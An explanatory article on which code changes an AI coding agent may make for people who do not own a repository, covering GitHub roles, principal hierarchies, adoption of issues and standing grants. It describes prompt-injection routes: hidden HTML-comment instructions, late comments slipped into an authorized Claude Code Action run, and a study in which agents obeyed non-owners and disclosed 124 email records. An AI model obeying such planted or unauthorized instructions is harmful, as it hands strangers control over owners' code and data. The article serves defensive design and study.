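# Which Code Changes an AI Agent May Make for Someone Who Does Not Own the Code

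## Who takes part when an agent changes a repository

An AI coding agent is a program built around a language model that takes a request in ordinary language, edits the files of a software project and runs its tests. Most projects keep their files in a repository, which also records every past change, on a hosting service such as GitHub. Many agents now work directly on these services and take tasks from bug reports, comments and chat messages. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent accepts tasks from Slack, Microsoft Teams and Jira as well as from GitHub, according to the company's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*.

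The people who write those messages often have no authority over the code. On a public project they may be customers or strangers, and inside a company they may be colleagues from another team. Some of the changes they request need no one else's agreement, but others need the agreement of someone responsible for the code. An agent that cannot tell the difference will either make unauthorized changes or refuse work it should have done.

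### From issue to merge

A change usually starts as an issue, a post in the repository's tracker that reports a bug or makes a request. Someone assigns the issue to an agent or mentions the agent in a comment. The agent works on a branch, a separate line of the code's history that leaves the main version untouched, and then opens a pull request, a set of proposed changes that others can inspect. Continuous integration (CI), the automation that builds and tests the code, runs on the proposed changes. A person reviews them, and someone merges them into the main branch.

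A person's role determines what they may do at each step. A GitHub repository that belongs to an organization has five roles (read, triage, write, maintain and admin), and each includes the powers of the one before. The following are the lowest roles that allow each step, taken from GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations*.

| Step | Lowest role |
|---|---|
| File an issue | Read |
| Label an issue or assign it to someone | Triage |
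| Push a branch to the repository | Write |
| Open a pull request from a fork (one's own copy of the repository) | Read |
| Start or re-run a CI workflow | Write |
| Give an approval that counts toward a required review | Write |
| Merge a pull request | Write |
| Merge into a protected branch without an approving review | Admin |
| Change the rules that protect a branch | Admin |

An admin can protect a branch by setting conditions on it, such as requiring a review before any merge. The maintain role, which matters little here, adds the right to push to protected branches and change some settings.

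A run of GitHub's agent, Copilot, begins when someone assigns an issue to it. GitHub then starts a temporary machine on which Copilot reads the code, edits it and runs the tests, for at most 59 minutes. Copilot can open one pull request for the task. By default, both Copilot and Anthropic's equivalent respond only to people with write access, though whoever configures Anthropic's can relax that. The person who starts the run need not be the person who wrote the request. A maintainer can assign a stranger's issue to the agent, which then works from the stranger's words. The stranger's name appears only in the issue, not in the project's history. According to GitHub's *Application card*, Copilot's commits (its recorded changes) list Copilot as author and the human who started the task as co-author.

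Copilot can push to only one branch, either a new one or the branch of the pull request where someone mentioned it. It cannot push directly to the main branch.

CI runs the proposed code before anyone has merged it, and it often holds secrets such as the keys to a production server. GitHub therefore does not run workflows, the scripts that make up its CI, on Copilot's pushes until someone with write access approves the run. An admin can turn this requirement off, but GitHub warns that unreviewed code from the agent may then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets. GitHub also tells reviewers to check changes to workflow files especially carefully.

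The agent's position inside the repository also affects whether CI runs can use the project's secrets. Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions* notes that on public repositories, GitHub withholds secrets from CI runs for pull requests from forks. An outsider's own pull request has to come from a fork, but an agent's branch can sit in the repository itself, where a CI run can use the secrets. Code that would run without secrets in an outsider's pull request may therefore run with them if an agent submits it at the outsider's request.

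Review and merging come last. Anyone with read access may comment on a pull request as a reviewer, but if the project requires an approval, it must come from someone with write access. GitHub also doesn't let the person who asked Copilot for a pull request approve it, according to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*. These checks depend on settings, and if no admin has set a rule for the main branch, anyone with write access can merge a change that nobody else has read.

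### Why anyone can ask

According to GitHub's *Creating an issue*, anyone with read access to a repository can file an issue if the repository has issues enabled. Everyone can read a public repository, so anyone with an account can usually file an issue there.

The arrangement made sense because an issue was only a message and changed nothing by itself. Somebody with write access read it, judged it, and either wrote the code or did nothing, so a foolish or hostile issue took up a few minutes of that person's time. In return, the maintainers learned about bugs from the people who ran into them.

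Merged pull requests on GitHub rose from about 25 million a month in January 2023 to more than 90 million, according to GitHub figures reported in Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026). GitHub says AI has made issues and pull requests easy to produce, while reviewing them takes as much effort as ever. During 2026 it gave maintainers several ways to limit submissions. In February it let them turn pull requests off or restrict them to collaborators (GitHub, *New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). In June it let them restrict issue creation to people with write access (GitHub, *Restrict issue creation to collaborators only*, 2026), and in August it allowed triagers to create issues under that restriction too (GitHub, *Triage role can bypass issue creation restrictions*, 2026).

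An admin has to turn these restrictions on, and by default anyone can file issues. GitHub designed the restrictions to limit volume, which is a different problem from the one an agent raises. They work by shutting people out altogether, so a project that closes its tracker to outsiders loses their bug reports as well as their other requests.

An agent that reads an issue may have permissions that the issue's author lacks, so the issue can do more than take up a maintainer's time. For example, installing Anthropic's GitHub app grants it read and write access to the repository's contents, issues, pull requests and workflows, among other things, and GitHub does not let the installer accept only some of these permissions. In its documentation, Anthropic tells organizations that want to grant less access to build a custom app limited to contents, issues and pull requests. Even that app can rewrite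 any ordinary source file, which the author of a typical issue cannot do.

### The confused deputy

Computer security has called a program in this position a "confused deputy" since the 1980s. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler, the program that translates source code into runnable code, had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's right, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

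The code that saved the debugging output had been correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy put the fault in the compiler's position: it "serves two masters and carries some authority from each", and it had no way to tell the system which authority to use for which file. He considered making the compiler check for sensitive file names but rejected the idea, because some users had good reason to write into that directory and the list of names would need revising whenever a new file appeared. Lists of protected files in a repository need the same revising. His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. A user who wanted output in a certain file would have to give the compiler a capability for it, and the compiler could write on that user's behalf only with that capability.

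A coding agent is in roughly the same position as the compiler. Its right to change the code comes from whoever installed it, but its instructions may come from whoever filed the issue. A programmer can repair a compiler so that it keeps its two sources of authority apart. The agent's problem is harder to fix because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the stranger's text as one sequence of words. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that nothing inside the model reliably separates them. He calls such models "inherently confusable" and recommends putting the firm limits outside the model, in ordinary software.

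His main concern is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. The kind of confusion Hardy describes can happen without an attacker. Even when a requester is open and acting in good faith, the agent can go wrong by assuming that someone who makes a clear request is entitled to the result.

David C relays a rule from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent handling an issue from a member of the public would then have only read access, but it could still propose a change from a fork, as anyone with read access may. GitHub's Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents inside GitHub's automation, takes a related approach. GitHub says the agent's job starts with read-only permission, and separate jobs with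 narrow permissions carry out any writes the workflow's author has allowed. On public repositories, the system also hides content from the agent unless it was written by an owner, member or collaborator, though the workflow's author can lift this filter.

Both designs limit the harm that a misplaced request can do, but they sort requests by who wrote them, regardless of what each request would change. For example, the filter hides an outsider's report of a spelling mistake just as it hides an outsider's request for new access rights.

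### Three meanings of "owner"

Sorting requests by who wrote them also requires knowing who the owner is, and people use the word for at least three parties.

The first participant is the repository's owner. According to GitHub's *Permission levels for a personal account repository*, a repository under a personal account has a single owner with full control, plus collaborators. A repository under an organization's account may have several owners, because every organization owner has admin access to all of the organization's repositories.

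A code owner is responsible for changes to only part of a repository. A file named CODEOWNERS lists which people or teams own which paths. GitHub requires code owners to have write access, which extends well beyond those paths. Someone listed for the login code can usually also merge a change to the CI scripts, even though nobody has put that person in charge of them. An agent that looks only at roles will therefore learn what GitHub permits a person to do but miss what the project has made that person responsible for.

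"Operator" is a clearer word for the party that deploys and configures the agent. The operator is often the repository's owner. Installing Anthropic's action requires admin access, and organization owners can bar Copilot from any of their repositories, according to GitHub. But anyone with write access can create a Copilot automation, a standing task available only in private and internal repositories, according to GitHub's *About Copilot automations*. It can run whenever somebody opens an issue, for example, or, since 2026, whenever somebody posts a comment containing a chosen phrase (GitHub, *Trigger Copilot automations with comments*). Only its creator can see the automation, though the repository's admins can see the sessions it starts. An engineer who owns nothing in either of the first two senses may therefore be the operator of an agent that edits the whole codebase.

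"Owner" on its own is best used only for a person or group with authority to approve changes to all or part of a repository. The requester is whoever asks for a change. A requester who lacks authority to approve that change is a non-owner for that request, even if they are a code owner for other files.

### One repository and five requests

In an invented example, a small online shop keeps its code in a public repository under an organization that Ana owns, so she has admin access. Ben, an engineer with write access, is the code owner of the directory `src/auth/`. Cleo uses the shop and files issues from her GitHub account, but she has no write access.

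Five files matter:

- `src/checkout.ts` holds the checkout page, including its messages and the tax calculation.
- `src/auth/session.ts` controls how long a user stays logged in.
- `package.json` lists the outside libraries that the shop depends on.
- `.github/workflows/test.yml` tells CI which tests to run, and when.
- `CODEOWNERS` records Ben's charge over `src/auth/`.

Ana has also installed a coding agent, which makes her its operator. It reads new issues, whoever files them, and it can edit any of the five files on a branch and open a pull request. One morning Cleo files five issues:

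1. Reword a message on the checkout page that she found confusing.
2. Fix the rounding of tax, which leaves some totals a cent off.
3. Keep users logged in for 30 days.
4. Replace the library that the shop uses to handle dates.
5. Skip a flaky test in CI, meaning one that sometimes fails when nothing in the code has changed.

The first two requests concern `src/checkout.ts`. The third concerns `src/auth/session.ts`, the fourth `package.json` and whatever code uses the library, and the fifth `.github/workflows/test.yml`. Cleo writes all five politely and gives a reason for each. The agent could push all of these changes to the repository, though Cleo could not push any of them herself. It has the same permissions for changing the checkout message as for changing the login period. Which of the five requests may it carry out on Cleo's authority alone?

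## Whose instructions an agent should follow

AI companies publish rules about which parties' instructions their models should act on. Anthropic and many researchers call these parties principals. If Cleo is a principal of Ana's agent, her issues are instructions, at least within limits. If she is not, the agent needs some other reason to act on them. Two of her five requests, the tax rounding fix and the 30-day login, are enough to test the possible answers.

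### What the published rules imply for an issue

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by source. Root rules, which nobody can override, come first, followed by OpenAI's system messages, instructions from developers (the customers who build applications on the models), instructions from users, and guidelines that context alone can override. Tool outputs and quoted or untrusted text come last. They have no authority of their own, and the model should act on instructions in them only if a higher-ranked source has delegated authority to them.

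OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values in October 2026, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Developers still direct applications within OpenAI's boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the boundaries set by OpenAI and developers, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged".

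Under these rules, the authority of Cleo's issue depends on the role the application gives to the message containing it. If Ana instructs the agent and the agent then fetches the issue with a tool, Cleo's words have no authority. If Ana's setup pastes the issue into the user's message without marking it as quoted or untrusted, they have a user's authority. Whoever wrote the setup may not have noticed they were giving Cleo's words that authority, because developers also use the user role for any data they want to give the model.

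Chat software makes it easy for an assistant to mistake a third party's words for its main user's. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) note this risk in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, a review of 58 studies of assistants that were built around one person and came to involve others. They also note that standard chat formats usually have a single "user" role for all human input.

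Mowshowitz reports that in the October revision, OpenAI moved its rule about limiting side effects from root level to user level. Users can explicitly override user-level rules, so an issue's author who counted as a user could try to waive this one, unless the developer had forbidden it.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) contains Anthropic's rules for its model, Claude. Claude's principals are Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and the end users. Claude should treat instructions from other people, documents, search results and tool outputs as information rather than as commands. For example, if a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take note of them but act on what its principals want. The same applies to an issue that Claude comes across while working for Ana.

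Anthropic also lets an operator give different users authority over different matters, as a company might put one person in charge of design and another in charge of resources. Ana could tell Claude that Ben makes decisions about the login code and that customers may only report faults. Without such an instruction, Claude has to work out from context whether Cleo is a user.

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and it requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans a revision to guide development from 2027. For Cleo's login issue, the draft implies that the agent should leave the issue unresolved if the project's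 rules block the change. It doesn't settle whether Cleo can set the agent to work on the issue.

All these texts describe the companies' aims. In OpenAI's own tests of compliance with the whole Model Spec, GPT-4o scored 72%, and the GPT-5 models tested, up to GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 82% to 89%. OpenAI has since released newer models.

### Three readings of a stranger's issue

An agent can treat Cleo's issue as information with no authority. OpenAI and Anthropic both take this approach to text that a model finds while working. It improves security because a stranger gains nothing by phrasing a request as a command. The agent can still learn from the issue. If Cleo reports that her total was a cent too high, the agent can run the calculation to check.

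However, confirming a fault doesn't give the agent a reason to repair it. If Ana has installed the agent and told it nothing else, it can report the rounding error but has no instruction to fix it. The login request has a better result, because the agent learns that a customer would like to log in less often, tells Ben, and leaves the code alone.

But Ana may have made Cleo a user by pointing the agent at a public tracker. OpenAI counts a person who chats with a shop's customer-service bot as a user, even though that person has no authority over the shop, because the shop set up the bot to serve its customers. It would also be odd for Ana to invite requests and have her agent ignore them all. If Cleo is a user, the agent fixes the tax rounding at once, which is probably what Ana wants.

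Treating Cleo as a user causes trouble with the login request. A user's instruction stands unless it conflicts with one from higher up, and Ana has never mentioned login periods. Unstated intentions can also override a user's instruction. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets up a bot to sell cars and a user orders it to sell one for $1. The bot should refuse, because the order conflicts with what the developer evidently wanted. But that order is absurd, whereas plenty of shops keep customers logged in for 30 days, so the agent can't infer from the request alone that Ana or Ben would object.

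The comparison with a customer-service bot is also limited because most of what a customer asks of such a bot concerns that customer's own order or account. A change to `src/auth/session.ts` would affect how long everyone who uses the shop stays logged in, including people who share a computer and would rather be logged out. Ana can choose to serve Cleo without letting Cleo decide for the other customers.

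The third possibility is to treat the issue as a proposal, which gains authority when an owner adopts it. Maintainers have long handled strangers' requests this way. If Ana reads Cleo's issue, agrees with it and assigns it to the agent, the request becomes Ana's. GitHub's and Anthropic's agents work this way by default, since someone with write access has to start them. Copilot's commits also name that person.

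Adoption works well for the login request. If Ben assigns the issue to the agent, the code owner has made the decision, and Cleo's lack of authority no longer matters. If another engineer assigns it, someone with write access has adopted the request, but that engineer has no authority over `src/auth/`, so the agent still needs approval from Ben or Ana.

For the tax rounding, the price of adoption is delay. A one-line fix waits until somebody reads the issue, and reading issues is part of the work that Ana hoped to save. It can also be unclear how much an owner has adopted. Cleo might have put both requests in one issue, titled "Tax is a cent off", with the longer login in the last paragraph. If Ana assigned it after a glance at the title, she agreed to the tax fix and may not have known about the rest. The agent should treat only the tax fix as adopted and ask about the login. (How it can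 confirm an adoption is the subject of the next section.)

I would not choose one of these readings for every issue. Cleo's words are information in all of them, but the readings differ on where the agent's authority to act comes from. An owner can give that authority for a single issue by adopting the issue, or in advance for a whole class of issues. So the claim that Cleo is a user is a claim about what Ana has authorized the agent to do for people like Cleo.

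### Data informs, grants authorize

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may do what to which resource. Traditionally, it relies on trusted code to fix in advance which requests a program can make. In *Access Control for Agentic AI*, Wei and Xiong (2026) argue that agents break this assumption because they choose their own steps and may base them on text that strangers wrote. They describe prompt injection as data that could be mistaken for authority, as when a document contains the words "also copy Bob", whereas many researchers treat it as a weakness in the model. They want systems to sort text before the model reads it, so that text that is only relevant to a decision can never be treated as the decision itself.

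In Wei and Xiong's design, an agent's authority comes from a grant, which a principal issues before the agent starts work. The grant sets out the effects the agent may produce: what it may read, what it may disclose and to whom, what it may change, and how much it may spend. Data can influence which of these effects the agent chooses, but it cannot add new ones. This is one of the paper's five formal results, each of which depends on a stated assumption. Wei and Xiong have not yet measured how such a system performs in use.

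Permission to correct the tax rounding would let the agent change the calculation in `src/checkout.ts`. Cleo's issue can help with that, for example by listing the items that produced the wrong total. If the issue also asks for a 30-day login, the agent learns that Cleo wants one but does not gain permission to add it.

Wei and Xiong define grants by their effects because an agent can often reach the same goal in several ways. To correct the rounding, it could change one line or add a decimal arithmetic library to `package.json`. Either would give Cleo the right total, but the library would also bring outside code into the shop. "Fix the rounding" permits both changes, while a grant that covers only the tax calculation rules out the library.

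Restrictions can also disappear as a request passes from one system to another. In Wei and Xiong's example, permission to send a particular summary to Alice becomes a credential for sending mail, and the mail service checks only that the credential is valid. Similarly, Ana might authorize a change to the tax calculation in her repository, which the agent makes using its general write access. Unless she has set further rules, GitHub checks only for that access.

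### How far "fix incoming bugs" reaches

Ana might put the standing instruction "Fix incoming bugs" in the agent's configuration. It is reasonable to call this a grant because she has authority over the code and gives the instruction before any issue arrives. If it were not a grant, she would have to adopt every issue separately, and the instruction would achieve nothing.

It is less clear what Ana has granted. She probably means "repair faults in the shop, and use the reports to find them". On that reading, the agent acts on her authority, and Cleo's issue is evidence of where a fault may be. Ana could instead mean "do what people ask for in bug reports", which would give strangers authority over the code.

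The agent therefore has to judge whether the shop has a bug. Totals that are a cent off probably count as one, and the agent can check the calculation against the tests and any documentation. If it finds that the shop deliberately rounds the tax on each item because the local tax authority requires it, there is no bug, and Ana's instruction doesn't cover Cleo's request.

The login request falls outside the instruction because Cleo is asking for a different policy. Nothing is broken, since Ben's code ends sessions when it is supposed to. Titling the issue "Bug: I keep getting logged out" would not make the policy a fault.

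A real bug in the login code is a harder case. Suppose `session.ts` should keep people logged in for 24 hours but logs them out after 24 minutes. Ana's instruction covers this bug, and she has the authority to approve a fix, but she may not have been thinking of authentication when she wrote it. A general instruction implies permission for the ordinary steps it requires, such as editing a function and adding a test. It is weaker evidence of permission for steps that are riskier or that its author was less likely to expect.

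One of OpenAI's examples shows that an explicit delegation has limits of this kind. A user tells the model to follow the security instructions on a company wiki, and the page includes directions to disable two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The model should ask the user to confirm before it does either. The example only partly supports caution about an honest bug report, because an attacker had altered the page. But the model sees only a surprising security change and can't be sure who is behind it. Ana's agent can diagnose the session bug and describe a repair, then ask Ben before changing the file.

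The scope of a standing instruction also depends on who gave it. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) treats delegation as a kind of contract and requires its scope to narrow each time someone passes it on, so nobody can delegate more authority than they have. If Ben set up an automation to fix incoming bugs, his instruction could cover `src/auth/` but could not authorize changes to the CI scripts, even though his write access would let him edit them.

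Ibrahim and Li take their idea of delegation from contract law, which distinguishes the person who delegates a duty, the person who performs it, and the "obligee", the person to whom it is owed. Cleo is closest to the obligee. The shop may owe her a correct total, but that doesn't entitle her to change what Ana has asked the agent to do.

Ana could prevent much of this uncertainty by writing a more precise instruction. An agent can think of actions that nobody listed, so Ibrahim and Li prefer to limit which resources it may use. Their example is an agent that may edit proposals but not budgets. OpenAI recommends agreeing on which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop to ask, and it requires a time limit as well. Ana might write:

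> Until 31 March, fix reported faults in the shop's existing behavior by editing code and tests outside `src/auth/`. Do not change dependencies, workflows or CODEOWNERS. If a fix needs any of these, describe it in the issue and ask an owner.

This lets the agent correct the tax rounding without waiting for Ana, but not change the login period. The exclusions should also cover indirect changes. Mowshowitz notes that the October 2026 Model Spec tells models not to get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. For example, even if the agent leaves `session.ts` untouched, it shouldn't make the checkout page quietly renew each customer's login for 30 days.

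Ana could also make the instruction too narrow. OpenAI warns that people who have to confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of confirming everything. If Ana has to approve every spelling correction, she may approve a change to the login period just as quickly.

### How agents treated non-owners in one experiment

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people other than an agent's owner give it instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make agents fail by interacting with them on a private Discord chat server and by email. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal assistants. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account and a memory that lasted between conversations. The agents could run any shell command and rewrite their own operating instructions. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude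 Opus 4.6, and newer models have since superseded both.

Shapira and colleagues define the owner as the person who sets up the agent, has administrative control over it and can change or revoke its permissions. A non-owner is anyone who interacts with it without administrative authority. These definitions are about control of the agent, so they don't apply directly to ownership of code in a repository. Ben would be a non-owner of Ana's agent, but he is the person it should ask about the login code.

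In the second of the study's eleven main case studies, the agents did most of what non-owners asked and disclosed 124 email records. They behaved roughly as if anyone who could message them were a user and their owners had set no limits. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the agents could carry out well-defined tasks but could not reliably recognize when to defer to their owners.

The study was exploratory. The researchers were looking for failures, so their examples show that failures can happen, but not how often they would happen in normal use. "Most" refers only to the requests the researchers chose to make. The study also did not test code review. A reviewer can reject a pull request before it affects anyone, but nobody can take back an email that an agent has disclosed.

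The agents did refuse some requests. One declined to help with email spoofing (forging a message's sender). They may have been better at recognizing requests that looked harmful than at recognizing people who had no authority to ask. That weakness would matter in Ana's repository, because a 30-day login looks harmless and Cleo asks for it politely.

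## Finding out who asked and whether an owner agreed

An owner can authorize work on a stranger's request by adopting it or by giving a standing instruction beforehand. Either way, a particular person does something at a particular time, and GitHub usually keeps a record of it. Before an agent changes any code, it should consult that record in this order:

1. Read the requester's identity from the platform, never from the text of the request.
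2. Look up what that account may do in the repository.
3. If the requester is a non-owner, look for an act of adoption by an owner, such as an assignment, a label or a command.
4. Fix the exact text that the owner adopted.
5. Leave out whatever non-owners added or edited afterwards.

Ordinary software around the model can do nearly all the work of finding out who asked and whether an owner agreed. It should do this work because a model cannot reliably distinguish a stranger's text from its operator's instructions. Only deciding how much the owner agreed to takes judgment.

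### Reading the account and its role

GitHub attaches an account to every issue and comment. If Cleo ends her login issue with "Ben said this is fine", she may well be telling the truth, but she wrote it from her account, so the agent still needs to find Ben's agreement in something his own account did. A signature at the bottom of a comment or a pasted email from Ana is no better evidence than Cleo's sentence. If a request arrives through Slack, the agent also needs a reliable link between the Slack account and a GitHub account, because people choose their own display names.

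Account names can also mislead. According to The Hacker News (2026), an earlier version of Anthropic's check accepted any account whose name ended in "[bot]", a flaw Anthropic has since fixed.

GitHub also labels each author by their association with the project: owner, member, collaborator, contributor or none. Authors can't edit this label, so it is better evidence than anything they write. OpenWrt, an open-source project that makes router software, has a workflow called *Claude Code Review* that starts Claude only for owners, members and collaborators. A note in the file describes these people as having write access, but a collaborator may have only the triage role, which doesn't include it. The label can also understate someone's standing. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) points out that GitHub lists an organization's member as a contributor if the membership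 is private. A loose check does little harm in OpenWrt's workflow, which reviews code and has no permission to change it, but an agent that edits code should look up the account's actual role.

### Which agents a stranger can start

By default, Cleo cannot start Copilot or Claude, since both require write access. Copilot also ignores comments from people without write access, according to Microsoft. Claude Code Action, Anthropic's software for running Claude inside GitHub's automation, checks for write access itself. If Cleo writes "@claude" in the title of a new issue, the run fails because her account lacks that access. The action also rejects bots unless the operator has listed them, which keeps bots from triggering Claude in a loop.

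An operator can use the `allowed_non_write_users` setting to exempt particular accounts from the write-access test, but must then supply an access token for the run. Anthropic discourages this except in workflows with very few permissions, such as one that only labels issues. Ana's agent takes requests from anyone and can edit all of her code, so the exception does not cover it.

The test also cannot be applied when no user caused the event, as in a scheduled run. If an operator had Claude go through the open issues every night, Claude would read Cleo's issue without any check on Cleo. With a plain written prompt, Claude starts such a run without access to a shell or GitHub's data, so the operator decides how much it can do by choosing which tools to grant.

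A Copilot automation can start whenever somebody opens an issue. By default, automations ignore events caused by people without write access, which GitHub says is meant to reduce the risk of prompt injection. Whoever creates the automation can choose to accept those events, which opens another way around the rule. Automations don't run in public repositories, so this choice doesn't expose an agent to the general public, but it can expose one to a colleague who has read access to a company's private code and no authority over it.

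| Agent and setting | Who can start a run | Works in public repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot, started by a person | People with write access | Yes |
| Copilot automation, default | People with write access, or a schedule | No |
| Copilot automation, opted in | People without write access too | No |
| Claude Code Action, default | People with write access, or a schedule | Yes |
| Claude Code Action with `allowed_non_write_users` | The listed accounts too | Yes |

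If an automation accepts a colleague's issue, GitHub attributes the resulting pull request to the automation's creator. This assigns responsibility fairly, since the creator wrote the standing instruction and chose to accept outside events. But the creator's name on the pull request doesn't show that the creator read the issue, so the agent should also name the issue's author there.

All of these tests apply to the person who starts the run, who need not be the person who wrote the issue.

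### Who gives the directive

In *How GitHub's agentic security principles make our AI agents as secure as possible*, GitHub (2025) asks "who issued the directive" when one person files an issue and another assigns it to Copilot. Under GitHub's design, the agent works with the permissions of the person who started it, so the directive comes from the assigner.

This answer is right about authority, and it also helps when the request is unclear. If the shop could lawfully round the tax in two ways, Ana should choose between them, even though Cleo wrote the issue.

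Some acts of adoption show the owner's intention more clearly than others. A command is the clearest because the owner writes it. If Ana writes "@claude fix the rounding, leave the login alone", the agent knows both what she wants changed and what she doesn't. When an owner assigns an issue, the agent knows that she endorses it but not which parts of it she considered.

A label is the weakest evidence that an owner agreed. Projects use labels such as "bug" to sort their issues, so a label should count as adoption only if the project has said so. The agent also has to find out who applied the label, since people with the triage role can label issues without write access. If a volunteer triager puts an "agent: go" label on Cleo's login issue, nobody with authority over the code has adopted it.

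Ben might also reply "Sounds reasonable" to Cleo and do nothing more. He has agreed with the idea, but he hasn't asked anyone to build it, and he may first want to think about people who share computers. The agent can ask him whether he wants the change made.

### How much an assignment covers

There is a reasonable case that an owner who assigns an issue to an agent has given it permission to make every change the issue describes. The owner could have read the whole issue and, as an adult, can be responsible for what they hand over. An agent that queried each paragraph would also be tiresome to use. Many issues describe only one change, which leaves little question about what the owner permitted.

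But an owner can assign an issue with one click, without reading all of it, as in the earlier case where Cleo asked for the longer login at the end of an issue about tax. If every sentence in an assigned issue counted as the owner's instruction, non-owners could gain authority over any file by mentioning it in the issue.

A workable rule is that an assignment covers what the issue is plainly about and the ordinary steps needed to do it. A protected change needs clearer evidence. It is enough that the change is the main subject of the issue or that the owner mentions it in their own words, as long as the owner has authority over the files concerned.

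Under this rule, if Ana assigns Cleo's issue about the flaky test, she has agreed to an edit to `.github/workflows/test.yml` that skips one test. She hasn't agreed to give the workflow new permissions, even if that edit would be in the same file and Cleo recommends it near the end of the issue. In that case, the agent should make the edit that skips the test and ask Ana about the permissions.

The rule will sometimes make the agent ask about something the owner had already noticed and wanted, and answering takes the owner a minute. Without the question, a change nobody agreed to is caught only if someone notices it while reviewing the finished code, which is a poor time to discover it.

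An adopted issue may also link to other material, such as a web page with installation steps or a second issue. The owner may not have opened the link, and the linked material can change, so the agent should not treat instructions in it as part of what the owner adopted.

### Fixing the text that the owner adopted

Authors can edit their issues at any time, and people can add comments while an agent is starting up, so the agent can read a different text from the one an owner approved. *Copilot or Coconspirator* (adnanthekhan, 2025) reported that an issue's text could change after a maintainer assigned the issue to Copilot but before Copilot read it. GitHub fixed this flaw in July 2025.

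According to the change description in its repository, Claude Code Action leaves out comments created or edited after the event that started the run, so that people can't alter the discussion the model reads once an owner has approved it.

In August 2026 Amartya Jha of the security company CodeAnt AI reported a flaw in how the action applied this cutoff. Jha explains in *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* that when a label started a run, the action checked whether the person who had applied the label had write access, and set the time after which it would ignore new comments. Each piece of code worked correctly on its own, but the two could refer to different events. The permission check used the event that had started the run, while the cutoff came from a separate lookup of the issue's history, which could return a later event caused by somebody else.

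As a result, a collaborator with the triage role could get new text into a run that a maintainer had already authorized, although the collaborator could not have started that run. Jha tested this on local copies with invented credentials. The maintainer asked Claude to copy a value from the discussion into a file, and the collaborator supplied one in a late comment. Claude committed and pushed the late value in every test where the cutoff had moved, but in none of the matching tests with the correct cutoff.

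The late comment contained only data and no instructions, so neither a filter that looks for suspicious commands nor a model that had learned to resist them would have found anything wrong with it. The fault was in the record of what the maintainer had approved.

Anthropic confirmed the flaw on August 13 and rated it high severity (7.5 out of 10). Exploiting it required a workflow that was triggered by a label and could write to the repository, a collaborator with the triage role, good timing, and a task whose result depended on the added text. Cleo can only read the repository, so she could not have exploited the flaw. When Jha finished his account on August 24, Anthropic had not confirmed a fixed version. Projects that trigger the action with a label should check whether their version contains a fix, and until then limit who can apply that label.

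Jha proposes carrying one event's identity through the whole run. The event that passes the permission check should also set the cutoff, and the software should stop if it can't identify which of several events passed. Checking that both events came from the same person helps but isn't enough, because one person can apply the same label twice. For an assigned issue, the equivalent is to save the issue's text as it stood when the owner assigned it, along with the owner's account and the time.

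### What non-owners add later

Suppose that an hour after Ana assigns the tax issue, Cleo comments, "It also happens with gift cards." Ana would probably want the agent to know this, but she hasn't seen the comment, and the rule for later comments also has to cover ones that add new demands. The agent can finish the work Ana assigned and mention the comment in its pull request, so that she can adopt it too. If Cleo edits the issue itself, the agent should keep to the saved version and tell Ana that the text has changed. If it has no saved version, it should ask her before continuing.

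A stricter method is to filter comments by author. GitHub says Copilot reads only issue comments from people with write access, and Anthropic added a similar filter to its action, according to NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code-action v1.0.37*. Such a filter also removes comments that the owner read before assigning the issue. If Cleo had explained in a comment how to reproduce the error, and Ana assigned the issue because of that explanation, Copilot would never see it. Ana would have to repeat the explanation in her own comment, which would also make clear that she has adopted it.

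Owners can't knowingly agree to text they can't see. A GitHub issue can contain HTML comments, which are notes that don't appear on the displayed page, but an agent that reads the raw text receives them. GitHub says it tries to remove invisible and masked text before Copilot reads an issue. Other agents may still receive text that the owner doesn't see.

### How often people write to agents in hidden text

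To count this hidden text, Nakibly and Babo collected every public issue and pull request that people created on GitHub from June to September 2026, about 95 million. They added roughly 48 million more items, including comments, from an archive of public activity going back to August 2025. Of the 142.7 million items, 4.9 million contained hidden text, most of it unrelated to AI. Two language models picked out text that seemed to address an agent, and the researchers then reviewed 5,251 items by hand.

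Nakibly and Babo ended up with 2,281 findings in 435 repositories, about 16 for every million items, and sorted them by whom the text would harm, if anyone.

| Use of the hidden text | Findings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | An agent claims an issue so that other agents skip it |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | A request that an AI reviewer write in Japanese |
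| Restricting or exposing agents | 345 | An instruction to leave part of a form for a person |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 | An attempt to obtain an access token |

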